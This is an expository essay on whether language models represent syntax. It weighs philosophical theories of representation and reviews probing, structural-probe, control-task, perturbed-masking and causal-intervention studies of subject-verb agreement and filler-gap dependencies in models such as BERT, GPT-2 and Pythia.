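Yetman asks what scientists gain by positing subpersonal representations, which belong to parts of a system and need not be conscious or available to the whole system. For example, a squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and in many conditions. A scientist could explain each route separately in terms of nerves and muscles, but would end up with a long list of explanations. If the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers all the routes.

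On Yetman's account, a system represents a feature if it has a state that carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. The four conditions are together enough for representation, though Yetman leaves open whether all of them are necessary. They are meant to exclude the loose use of "representation" common in machine learning, which the philosopher William Ramsey has criticised.

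The rival explanation is that language models memorise text and look up their answers, with some randomness. Yetman argues that this fails in some key cases, leaving representation as the only plausible explanation. Subject-verb agreement shows the problem with lookup. With 1,000 nouns, each singular or plural, there are four million openings of the form "The keys to the cabinet". Adding one more phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet near the door", makes it eight billion. A model that looked up whole openings would need an entry for every one, while a model with a state for the subject's number needs only the number of each noun and a way to identify the subject.

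However, a system can work without either lookup or representation. A mechanical calculator, for example, handles new sums without looking them up or representing the rule for carrying. Evidence against lookup therefore shows only that a model has some general mechanism. Establishing that a particular state within that mechanism is a representation also requires showing that the state meets Yetman's conditions.

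Frances Egan defends a deflationary alternative. According to Egan, a computational theory describes the vehicles in a system and the mathematical function it computes. Saying that a vehicle means "fly" or "edge" adds a gloss that helps people see how the computation accomplishes a task that interests them. A multiplication in the next layer of a network gives the same result whatever its inputs are about. So there may be no further fact about what the inputs mean, and different glosses may suit different purposes. A biologist who studies how frogs feed might say that the frog's state means "fly", while one who studies their eyesight might say it means "small dark thing".

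On the deflationary view, some glosses are still better than others. "The subject is plural" helps researchers predict how a model will handle a new sentence only if the state carries that information and the model uses it. But the view makes error depend on the explainer's interests, and frogs snapped at the wrong things long before there were biologists to explain their behavior. A defender can reply that the frogs' failure to get food is a fact about the frogs, and that it doesn't require their brain states to have had contents.

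### When would an activation mean "the subject is plural"?

Suppose that the number from the beginning of this section is sometimes high after "The key to the cabinets", and that the model then wrongly prefers "are". The theories describe this differently:

| Theory | When the activation means "the subject is plural" | What the high value after "The key to the cabinets" is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | When plural subjects reliably cause high values | Not an error, if nearby plural nouns are also regular causes |
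| Information and use | When the choice of verb also depends on this information | A cause of the wrong verb, but not yet an error itself |
| Function from training | When training kept the state because it tracked plural subjects | A misrepresentation |
| Exploited correspondence | Only if the model uses relations among several such states | No verdict on a single two-valued state |
| Yetman's conditions | When using the information also makes agreement robust | Not settled, since the conditions include no standard of error |
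| Gloss | When this description helps to explain agreement | An error relative to the task that the researcher has in mind |

Millière and Buckner describe a test for such errors. Researchers check whether the state has its plural value when the model wrongly chooses "are". If so, they change that value to singular and leave the rest of the activation alone. If the model now chooses "is", they have evidence that the error occurred because the model misrepresented the subject. But this conclusion depends on a theory on which the state is supposed to track the subject. Without one, the result shows only that a high value causes "are" and a low value causes "is".

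The state also carries information about the next verb, so its content might be "a plural verb comes next" rather than anything about the subject. It could even be an instruction, "use a plural verb", which could not be false, though a later layer might fail to carry it out. Yetman mentions the distinction between states that are supposed to fit the world and states that the world is supposed to fit, but discusses only the first kind. One way to decide is to look at sentences where the verb doesn't show number, such as "The keys to the cabinet fell". If the state is still high just before "fell", and the model later uses it to choose "they" over "it", then "the subject is plural" explains more than either alternative.

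Mistakes in the training text are a harder case for the theory of function. People sometimes write sentences like "The cost of the improvements have not yet been estimated". According to Williams, success in the first stage of training means predicting the words that actually follow, here "have". If writers often made this mistake, training would favour a state that was high in such sentences, even though the subject is singular. We could say that this state correctly tracks which verb writers use, or that it wrongly marks the subject as plural. The second description is more plausible as long as most writers follow the agreement rule, because most of the state's usefulness then comes from matching the subject.

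The theories also disagree about a network with no history. Suppose an untrained network started, by chance, with exactly the same weights as a trained model. It would get agreement right, and its states would meet Yetman's conditions. But if content requires a history of selection, those states would not represent anything yet. If an engineer had set the weights by hand instead, the engineer's intentions might give the states functions, as Millière and Buckner allow for some artificial systems.

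Actual language models have a training history, which affects how Rey's dispute with Adger applies to them. For Adger, a noun phrase is a configuration of the speaker's own brain, so a brain state has nothing separate to match or fail to match. But a language model receives sentences that people wrote, and whether the subjects of those sentences are singular or plural doesn't depend on the model. If training preserved a state because it matched the grammatical number of those subjects, the theory of function gives the state a content that can be false. Adger's view of speakers could still be correct, because it concerns the people whose grammar the model has to track.

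## Reading syntax out of a model's activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's activations, which people can't interpret by eye. For example, a probe might predict whether the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural from pythia-1b's activation at "cabinet". To train this probe, researchers run the language model on sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, and copy the activation at a chosen word and layer. They train the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from the copied numbers, leaving the language model unchanged, and test it on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "plural" if the total is above a threshold.

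If the probe does well, the activations carry information about the subject's number, as the information condition requires. But a raw score means little by itself. If 70% of the test sentences have singular subjects, a probe that always predicts "singular" is right 70% of the time. A probe that can learn complicated rules may also work out much of the grammar itself.

### The structural probe

A syntax tree is harder to find than grammatical number because it relates every word in a sentence to every other. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) devised a way to look for whole trees, based on the idea that words close together in the tree might also be close together in some part of the space of activations.

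In the dependency tree for "The chef ran", "ran" is the root, "chef" depends on "ran", and "The" depends on "chef". There is one link between "The" and "chef", one between "chef" and "ran", and two between "The" and "ran". The probe consists of a matrix B, a table of weights that projects each activation to a new list of numbers, often a shorter one. Training adjusts B so that, for every pair of words *i* and *j*,

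d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here d(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j in the tree, hᵢ and hⱼ are their activations, and the right-hand side is the squared straight-line distance between the projected activations.

Suppose each activation has only three numbers: (1, 0, 5) for "The", (0, 0, 2) for "chef" and (0, 1, 9) for "ran". If training finds a B that drops the third number, the projected points are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1).

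| Pair | Squared distance before projection | Squared distance after projection | Links in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The, chef | 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| chef, ran | 0 + 1 + 49 = 50 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| The, ran | 1 + 1 + 16 = 18 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

The original distances put "ran" closer to "The" than to "chef", but the projected ones match the tree exactly. Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this worked better in practice, but there is also a geometrical reason to do it. If a word has three children, each child should be one unit from the parent and two units from the other children. Ordinary distances can't do this, because any two children would have to be on opposite sides of the parent, and a third can't be opposite both. Squared distances can, because each link can be one unit long and at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the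 squared distance between two words is then the number of links between them.

Hewitt and Manning trained a single matrix to work for every sentence, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* that linguists had already parsed. To reconstruct the tree of a new sentence, a program joins the closest pairs of words, without making loops, until all the words are connected. This doesn't show which word in each pair is the head, so they trained a second probe to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree, which is 0 for "ran", 1 for "chef" and 2 for "The".

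They tested BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent model. The table shows the percentage of links the probe recovered and the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances, which is 1 when both rank the word pairs in the same order.

| Input | Links recovered | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No vectors; each word simply joined to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
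| Those vectors averaged with their neighbours' | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Those vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The untrained layer is the most informative baseline, because it mixes information between words as ELMo does but has learned nothing. The 17-point gap between it and ELMo's first layer must therefore come from ELMo's training, which included no trees. The arrangement was also compact, since projecting BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional activations to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement.

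### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A more powerful probe would almost certainly recover more links, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledge, but it would be less clear whether the language model had represented those links or the probe had learned to work them out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. In one task, the probe had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "chef" might always be number 12 and "ran" always number 30. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its number. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

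A linear probe gave 97.2% of words the right part of speech and 71.2% the random number assigned to them, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons did about as well on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but also got 92.8% of the random numbers right. For syntactic links, the control task attached each word to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence, depending on a random choice for that word. The probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the arbitrary ones.

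A probe with low selectivity could have scored well by memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model, even though the probe may have used syntactic information in the activations. Simply making the probe smaller can raise selectivity. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten neurons, accuracy on parts of speech stayed at 97.2% and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points.

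This objection is weaker against the structural probe, which did much worse with the untrained layer than with BERT. If the probe could learn to parse from any vectors that identify the words, the scores should have been closer. But it might still rely on what words mean. "Chef" and "cooked" often belong together, so a probe could guess that they are linked without any information about the grammar of the particular sentence.

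### Nonsense words and synonyms

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary English sentences with invented words that had suitable endings, so each sentence kept its syntax tree but lost most of its meaning. For BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, they trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones.

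Every score fell. The three models lost an average of 15.4 percentage points with a probe that learns to predict the tree's links directly, although BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that had only word vectors and positions. The structural probe's results were worse. BERT's lead in rank correlation over a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for a sentence's length fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from joining each word to the next.

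Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, since the probes were trained only on meaningful sentences. The invented words are also new to the language models, which may process them less well than real ones. But the fall shows that part of the original scores came from something other than syntax. They add that the task is easier than it sounds, because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, compared with more than a billion if they have both. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues have since built a framework for making nonsense test sentences in many languages (*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, 2024).

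*Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023) tested probes on sentences with up to three words swapped for synonyms. For instance, "I loved the atmosphere here and the food is good" became "I loved the aura here and the nutrient is good". The syntax tree stayed the same, but the percentage of its links that the probes recovered fell by more than half.

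There are several reasons to discount this large drop. For each sentence, La Malfa and colleagues counted only the substitution that did the most damage. Some substitutions also spoiled the grammar, as when "surround" replaced "Environment" in the name "Environment Canada". The drop also depends on the measure. The rank correlation between true and predicted distances barely changed when they swapped two words, though they take this as a reason to distrust the correlation.

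La Malfa and colleagues' most useful result may be a comparison with GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that give a word the same vector in every sentence. Such a vector can't contain the tree of a particular sentence, but their probes did only slightly worse with these vectors than with BERT's activations. In Hewitt and Manning's experiment, the probes did much worse with vectors that ignore context. La Malfa and colleagues used probes with about ten million adjustable weights and gave them the vectors for the whole sentence, so the probes could probably learn a good deal of parsing themselves, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang warned about.

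### Closeness in the tree and closeness in the sentence

A probe can recover many links by favouring neighbouring words. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* examines how much this affects the structural probe and an extension called the polar probe, which also uses the angle between projected vectors to identify the type of link, such as "subject of". The researchers trained both probes on activations from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one factor at a time.

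Both probes did far better than a baseline that uses only word order. But their accuracy dropped by about 40 percentage points when adverbs put three words between the subject and its verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks". Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover. The predictability of the words had little effect. This fits the idea that syntax is independent of what people are likely to say, though the words were all real ones that the model had seen before.

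The probes did badly on the kind of sentence linguists use to distinguish tree structure from word order. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to attach the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and they produced more wrong analyses than right ones. They had more trouble when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", perhaps because "cat" could then be the subject of "moves". In agreement tests, by contrast, a noun of the other number causes errors.

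These mistakes undermine the claim that the distances match the tree because they reflect syntactic structure. When word order and tree structure disagree, the distances often follow word order. The mistakes don't show that the models themselves misidentify the subject. Pythia-1b gets agreement right in such sentences, although one small experiment on a different model can't establish what Llama or Mistral does. The paper suggests several possible causes: most of the links in the probes' training data joined adjacent words, the models may encode syntax in a way that no linear projection can capture, or the models' own analysis may be wrong.

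*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) studies how such arrangements develop. It reports a similar problem and offers a way to check for it. The study applied the structural probe to speech models as well as text models, looking for three kinds of distance: how differently two vowels are articulated, how far apart two nouns are in a dictionary-like network of categories, and how many links separate two words in a syntax tree.

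The best rank correlation for syntax was 0.76 in a speech model, 0.81 in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and 0.82 in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion, so larger models barely improved on smaller ones. The correlations for noun meanings were much lower, at 0.1, 0.29 and 0.41. But speech models trained only on music, environmental sounds or French also scored fairly high for English syntax. Orhan and colleagues therefore compared the probes' distances with those in a simple chain of words. The chain fitted about as well as the real syntax trees for these control models, but the trees fitted better for the models trained on English speech.

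They also probed a speech model at many points in its training. The arrangement of vowels appeared first, then a partial arrangement of noun meanings, and finally syntax. Each stage took roughly ten times as much data as the one before. Children follow a broadly similar order, but the networks needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much data as children do. These results are further evidence that the arrangement comes from learning English rather than from the network's design. However, an average over ordinary sentences can still hide failures on the hard ones.

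### Trees without a trained probe

*Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for syntax in BERT without training a probe, so there is no probe that could learn the task itself. It uses BERT's ability to fill in missing words. In "The chef ran", for example, the method hides "chef" and records the vector that BERT computes in its place. It then hides "ran" as well and records the vector for "chef" again. The distance between the two vectors measures how much "ran" affects BERT's prediction of "chef". Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences, which a standard algorithm turns into a tree by favouring the strongest ones.

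On one set of sentences, this method recovered 52.1% of the links, ignoring their direction, compared with 39.9% for a chain that joins each word to the next. When direction counted, the scores were 41.7% and 35.0%, and a version of BERT with random weights scored only 10.2%. So BERT's training clearly matters, but Wu and colleagues concede that most of what the method finds is simple and local. They gave the program the correct root of every sentence, for both BERT and the baselines.

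Some of the method's differences from the linguists' trees were reasonable. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", while in the standard analysis the head is "Sunday". Linguists disagree about which word should be the head. Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT has "learned its own syntax" instead of copying a human design.

Buder-Gröndahl tested this idea by comparing the trees that perturbed masking extracts from BERT with dependency trees drawn under Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme. The two diverged in several major ways, and the differences didn't match anything in linguistic theory. Buder-Gröndahl therefore questions whether human grammar is the right comparison at all. If the differences had been like the choice between "on" and "Sunday", one could say that BERT follows a different but recognisable grammar.

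The algorithm always produces a tree, even from a table of random numbers, so getting a tree from BERT is no evidence that BERT has one. One word can also influence another for reasons other than syntax. In "She added salt and some freshly ground pepper", hiding "salt" probably makes "pepper" harder to guess because people often put both on food. Perturbed masking removes the worry about what the probe has learned, but it doesn't show whether the influences are syntactic.

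### Trees in behaviour and trees in text

Liu and colleagues looked for trees in behavior rather than activations. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024), they gave people and language models an unfamiliar task: working out from one example which words to delete from a sentence. According to the abstract of the 2025 journal version, reproduced in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, the 372 human participants spoke Chinese, English or both. People and models such as ChatGPT both tended to delete whole phrases, or constituents. From these choices, Liu and colleagues could reconstruct a tree consistent with the linguists' tree. They conclude that people and models have latent representations of constituents and actively use them.

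The experiment has an advantage over probing because it gave the models a task for which phrases were useful, without training anything to find syntax trees. But the result concerns behaviour, so in Devitt's terms it shows that the models respect constituent structure in a new task, not that they represent it.

The linguist Mark Liberman made a different objection in *Latent trees*, a post on the blog Language Log. He argues that constituent structure is obviously implicit in the statistics of word sequences, provided that whatever produced the sequences was sensitive to constituents. Linguists have had methods for extracting this structure for about 70 years. One of Liberman's examples uses only counts of adjacent words in a collection of medical texts. "Sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422, so "sickle cell anemia" divides into "sickle cell" and "anemia". "Rat bile" occurs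 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366, so "rat bile duct" divides into "rat" and "bile duct".

This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, since a model could learn constituents from such statistics and then represent them. But it makes their discovery weaker evidence for anything more than statistical learning. A commenter on the post accepted the argument for constituents but doubted that it extends to agreement or to what pronouns refer to. Liberman replied that there have been many statistical approaches to those as well.

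### Grammaticality and probability

If a model learned only which sequences are likely, it should have no separate way of marking which are grammatical. An ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a grammatical one. People often make mistakes like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", while a correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole may be so unusual that hardly anyone would write it.

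Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, then made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" The probe received the activation at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark. They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written or collected to illustrate particular grammatical errors, which rarely look like random damage.

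In six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, the probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the probability the model assigned to each sentence. The probability did better than the probe on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, so the probe was measuring more than probability.

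The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, it scored a randomly chosen correct Swedish sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability and 50% for guessing. For Chinese, the figures were 67% for the probe and 58% for probability. When the Dutch sentences came in closely matched pairs, however, probability was still more accurate.

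There is good evidence that language models' activations contain some trace of the distinction between grammatical and likely sentences, which Roni Katzir has argued is "entirely foreign" to them. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) argues that the organisation of a model's activations is better evidence of sensitivity to grammar than its probabilities are, as long as researchers rule out explanations based on other properties that correlate with grammaticality.

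That qualification matters for Wang and colleagues' probe, because random damage makes a sentence strange in many ways at once. The probe also succeeds with subtler errors, so it probably does not detect only obvious disorder. But a single score for a whole sentence does not show which words form a phrase. If an activation did represent that a sentence is ungrammatical, it would have metalinguistic content without representing a syntax tree.

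### What a successful probe establishes

A probe that works on new sentences, beats good baselines and can't easily memorise the answers shows that activations carry information about syntax. The structural probe, when it works, also shows that part of BERT's activation space has an approximately tree-like arrangement, because a single projection makes the distances between word vectors follow distances in the syntax tree across thousands of sentences. This would not happen if the model stored each tree under an arbitrary code.

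We can't conclude that a model's activations represent syntax trees just because a probe can recover trees from them. When the probe's distances put "cabinet" next to "are", they are wrong by the standard of the researchers' tree. A researcher who prefers "on" as the head of "on Sunday" can train a second probe on the same activations, and some distances that were errors for the first probe will be correct for the second. The standard of correctness therefore comes from the labels. For an activation to represent something, it would need a standard that doesn't depend on the labels, such as one set by a function it acquired in training.

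A probe's failure is equally hard to interpret, because a model could have a state that marks "keys" as the subject even if its distances put "cabinet" closer to the verb.

Orhan and colleagues give one reason to think that the models use these arrangements. Neurons compute weighted sums, so later layers can read anything a linear probe can. But they may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's predictions change.

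## Testing whether a model uses the syntax it carries

A probe can find information that a model never uses. For example, a model's activation at "cabinet" might contain the information that the subject is plural, even if the model's choice between "are" and "is" depends on something else. Researchers can test whether the model uses this information with an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activation and checking whether the choice of verb changes.

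### Erasing and flipping number

Once a probe has learned to tell plural subjects from singular ones, its weights give a direction in the space of activations. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that the activation at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" is h = (4, 2), and that the direction for grammatical number is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of one. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a reading of 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Positive readings go with plural subjects and negative readings with singular ones. An experimenter can erase the reading or flip it:

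```
erase:  h − (h · u)u   =  (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8)  =  (1.6, −1.2)    new reading:  0
flip:   h − 2(h · u)u  =  (4, 2) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8)  =  (−0.8, −4.4)   new reading: −4
```

Neither change affects the direction at right angles to u, which is (0.8, −0.6). The reading along that direction is 2 before and after, so any information there survives. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activation. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

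| Activation at "cabinet" | "are" | "is" | Odds of "are" against "is" | Odds if the information is idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Number erased | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Number flipped | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 |

An intervention can also change the verb by damaging the model. One check is whether the combined probability of the two verbs stays about the same. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, lower their score for an intervention if it changes that total or the total probability of words other than verbs. Another check is to erase the same number of random directions, which should have little effect.

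Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, ran an early version of this test on BERT. They hid the verb in Wikipedia sentences and measured how often BERT gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. After they erased one direction, a new probe could still detect number along another, so they kept training probes and erasing directions until a linear probe could no longer detect it. At nouns, this meant erasing between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

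| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the hidden verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 6 | 22 to 32 | 0 to 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 23 to 33 |

Erasing random directions never lowered the score by more than 6 points. BERT therefore uses the number information at the subject in its early layers and at the verb's position in its late ones. A probe could read the noun's number from the subject's activation almost perfectly in every layer, but from layer 9 onwards erasing it had no effect on the verb, so BERT carries the information there without using it.

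Much of the information about the subject's number reaches the verb indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every word from doing so. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao (2023) also manipulated BERT's encodings of subject number and could predict the effect on its verbs.

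Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, extended the test to six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) to a Qwen2.5 model (32 billion). Schiffman looked for directions along which activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". In each model, a single direction governed agreement. Removing it made agreement worse, and flipping it reversed the model's preference. When Schiffman flipped it during free text generation, the models reversed grammatical number throughout the text.

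Lasri and colleagues removed dozens of directions to eliminate everything a linear probe could read. Schiffman was looking only for what affects the verb, and removed just one. The contrast suggests that models carry much more information about grammatical number than they need for agreement, although the two studies used different models.

### Circuits for agreement

A direction shows where a model keeps information, but not how the information gets there or what happens to it next. A circuit is the set of components that produces a particular behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2024) identified an interpretable circuit for subject-verb agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov built on their work, using some of their sentences.

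Solinsky and Pakhomov studied Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, and checked some of their results on two larger ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of active "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as plural nouns. For pairs like "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", Solinsky and Pakhomov copied the value of one feature from one sentence into the other. They then measured the change in the model's preference between singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. A score of 1 means that the swap produced the whole difference between the two sentences, and 0 means that it had no effect. These are the scores for the most important feature of the noun's initial vector:

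| Model | Making a plural subject singular | Making a singular subject plural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Nearly all the number features Solinsky and Pakhomov found in these initial vectors were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. They conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, as English does when it adds "-s" to "key".

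In Pythia-70M, attention carries the plural information from the noun to the last word before the verb, either directly or through the word just after the noun. There it activates features that favour plural verbs and suppresses one that favours singular verbs by default. One of the plural-verb features also raises the probability of French "sont" and Portuguese "são", which both mean "they are".

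Some plural features had no effect on verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov changed them. Another strongly promoted plural verbs when they raised it at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog bites". But when they left the model alone, that feature depended on whether "dog", not "man", was singular or plural, so the model wasn't using it to make the next verb agree with "man". Because an intervention can show what a feature is able to do without showing what it normally does, researchers also have to check that the feature normally varies with the subject's number before concluding that the model uses it for agreement.

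### Fillers and gaps

Besides agreement, syntax includes links between fillers and gaps. In "I know who the man liked", the filler "who" is linked to a gap after "liked", where the object would normally be. The sentence can therefore end there, while "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether models handle different filler-gap constructions in the same way. They studied seven, including questions, relative clauses and clefts like "It was the boy that the man liked", in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights.

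Their intervention replaces the reading along one direction with the reading from another sentence. If b is the activation for "I know that the man liked", s is the activation for "I know who the man liked" and a is the direction, the new activation is

b + (s · a − b · a)a

Training adjusts the direction *a* until the model predicts a full stop instead of "him". Boguraev and colleagues then tested the direction on constructions they left out of training. It worked much better on these than on two controls, subject-verb agreement and verbs that differ in whether they take an object. In sentences with one clause, the difference was significant at every word position they tested.

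Training searches for a direction that produces the desired change, so a sufficiently powerful search might find one even if the model had no such mechanism. The transfer to new constructions is evidence against this. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes another check, which keeps the same sentences but uses arbitrary target words. A well-calibrated intervention should not transfer to these arbitrary targets.

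The shared mechanism is less abstract than a linguist's rule. Transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people ("who") or both about things ("what"), although this makes no difference to the syntax. Transfer tended to run from common constructions to rarer ones. Directions learned from sentences with one clause transferred only weakly to sentences with two. The results support a partly shared way of handling gaps that still depends on the particular words and the number of clauses.

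### Learning from restricted text

Ordinary training text contains many sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", so a model might have learned a rule specific to this pattern. Researchers can rule this out by controlling the training text.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports an experiment in which transformers learned to put past-tense sentences into the present. In the present-tense training examples, no phrase came between the subject and the verb, so the examples fitted both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the most recent noun". For "My newt near the elephants ran", the first rule correctly gives "runs" and the second gives "run". The transformers systematically favoured the second rule, which is based on word order.

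Ahuja and colleagues (2025) got a different result. Their models, according to Millière and Buckner, were trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent, but still got agreement right when many words came between them. Futrell and Mahowald describe a similar result for turning statements into questions. Earlier recurrent networks had learned a shortcut based on word order, but Ahuja and colleagues' models learned the rule based on sentence structure from the same examples because their training objective was more realistic.

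A model can't have memorised patterns missing from its training text, so this is good evidence for a general rule. The two studies together also show that the examples alone don't determine which rule a network learns. But the evidence is behavioural, so it shows only that the models follow the rule in new sentences.

### When the model picks the wrong verb

Models still make mistakes that researchers can study. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) reports that, in sentences like the running example, GPT-2 always preferred the right verb after plural subjects but only 79% of the time after singular ones. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time.

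Millière and Buckner start from errors like these to test for misrepresentation. They check whether the model's state reads as the wrong grammatical number and whether correcting the state corrects the verb. Harding required that a state be able to misrepresent in order to count as a representation. Millière and Buckner, following David Chalmers, instead treat this ability as something a good theory of content should allow for.

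In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) came close to carrying out the whole test, using a recurrent network. They trained probes to read the verb's correct number from the network's state. In the second of its two layers, a probe of the network's memory was right 91% of the time on sentences where the network chose the right verb, but only 65% of the time where it chose the wrong one. In the sentences the network got wrong, the probe was wrong more often than right just after an attractor.

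They then tried correcting the network's state after it had read the subject, by nudging its activations towards the value that the probe would classify correctly. Before the correction, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". Afterwards it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. Its predictions for the other words hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense ones. The first increase amounts to only three more correct answers out of 41, and the second to 18 out of 369.

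This isn't quite the full test, because Giulianelli and colleagues examined the errors in one set of sentences and made the corrections in another. They also corrected the state in every sentence, whether or not it was wrong, and did not report how often correcting a wrong state repaired a wrong verb. A complete test would follow each wrong verb through all the steps.

The number of errors that fail the test would also matter. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied recurrent networks that predicted word endings in Basque. Often, when a network chose the wrong ending, its state still contained the information needed for the right one, so the error came from how the network used its state rather than from a false state.

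Solinsky and Pakhomov ran part of the test on Pythia-70M, a transformer. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be "likes", to agree with "mother". But the plural subject "boys" activates a plural-verb feature at every later word in the clause, which makes the model more likely to predict "like". Removing this feature from the last word eliminated much of that effect.

Although this looks like the correction of a false state, the intervention would have the same result if the feature were correct. The feature is false if it means "the subject of the next verb is plural". If it means "the main subject is plural", it is correct, and the model will need it for a later verb. The model's mistake is then to let it affect the verb that goes with "mother".

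### A representation or a step in a process

These experiments make it very unlikely that the models only conform to the agreement rule through a separate habit for each noun and verb. If they did, changing one feature would not shift the preference across hundreds of verbs. But Pythia-70M doesn't have a single mechanism either. One of its plural features responds most strongly to words for people, such as "women" and "teachers", and another to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". It also uses different circuits for different sentence types. This partly supports the suggestion in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* that models rely on narrower patterns. In Gemma and Llama, a single plural feature was dominant, so larger models may come closer to a general rule.

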